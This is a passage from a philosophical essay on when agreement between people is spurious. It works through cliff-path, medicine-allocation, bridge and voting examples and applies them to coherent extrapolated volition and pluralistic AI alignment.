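Suppose the fog lifts and the walkers at the fork see that the cliff is on the left. The parachutist still wants to go left, but the first walker now wants to go right. Now that they share the same beliefs about the cliff, they no longer agree on a path. The guide knows both informed preferences but still has to choose. Most people would choose the right-hand path because missing a jump is a much smaller loss than dying, but this weighs one person's stakes against the other's and doesn't correct a mistake by either. In Critch's terms, when people share beliefs, the weights given to their preferences stay at their starting values, and the facts about the cliff don't determine what those values should be.

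People can also agree only because they share the same uncertainty. In *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012) imagine two children, Adam and Bill, who will go blind unless a stranger, Teresa, gives them both one of two medicines. The first leaves each child with considerably impaired sight, worth 0.8. The second gives one child excellent sight, worth 1, and leaves the other with a severe impairment, worth 0.65, and each child is equally likely to get either result. The second medicine's expected value for each child is (1 + 0.65) / 2 = 0.825, so a guardian acting for either child would choose it.

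None of the guardians has made a mistake, and everyone shares the same correct probabilities, so this agreement lacks the duel's faults. But if the guardians knew how the risky medicine would turn out, one of them would object. Teresa thinks helping the worse-off child matters more than a slightly larger total. She doesn't know which child that would be, but she knows she would choose the equal medicine once she found out. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve argue that she should therefore choose it now, because it is irrational to go against a ranking you know you would hold whatever you learned.

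This is a good argument for someone who shares Teresa's concern for the worse off. Someone who cares only about the total would still choose the risky medicine with full information, since its total is 1.65 rather than 1.6 whichever child does better. Teresa therefore learns from full information that the children's interests conflict, but not how to settle the conflict.

Mongin also describes a version of the bridge example in which everyone knows that the bridge will end the old way of life and make poor people's lives more convenient. The "cynics" want the first effect and put up with the second, while the "sentimentalists" do the opposite, so both groups want the bridge. Mongin calls this agreement spurious too. I find that less convincing than his original example, because nobody will discover that they were wrong, and both groups will get a result they prefer on balance. But he is right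 that they haven't agreed about what makes the bridge good, and they may quarrel if someone proposes a way to have one effect without the other.

*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) argues that an AI serving everyone has very little to aim at because people's values conflict. The more people it serves, the less their preferences overlap, until they share only ideas such as justice and welfare, which are too vague to guide it. This adds to the worry that CEV might give an AI little to act on. But the first walker and the parachutist could both support a rule that helpers should tell people where the cliffs are, since both need to know.

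Agreement on a rule can be spurious as well. In an example from *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025), some voters want an amendment to pass and the rest want it to fail, and each side believes that more than two-thirds of voters agree with it. Everyone therefore supports a rule requiring a two-thirds majority. Believers and atheists might both support CEV in the same way, each expecting humanity to adopt their view once it knew more. At least one side would be wrong, and might withdraw its support if it knew the result in advance.
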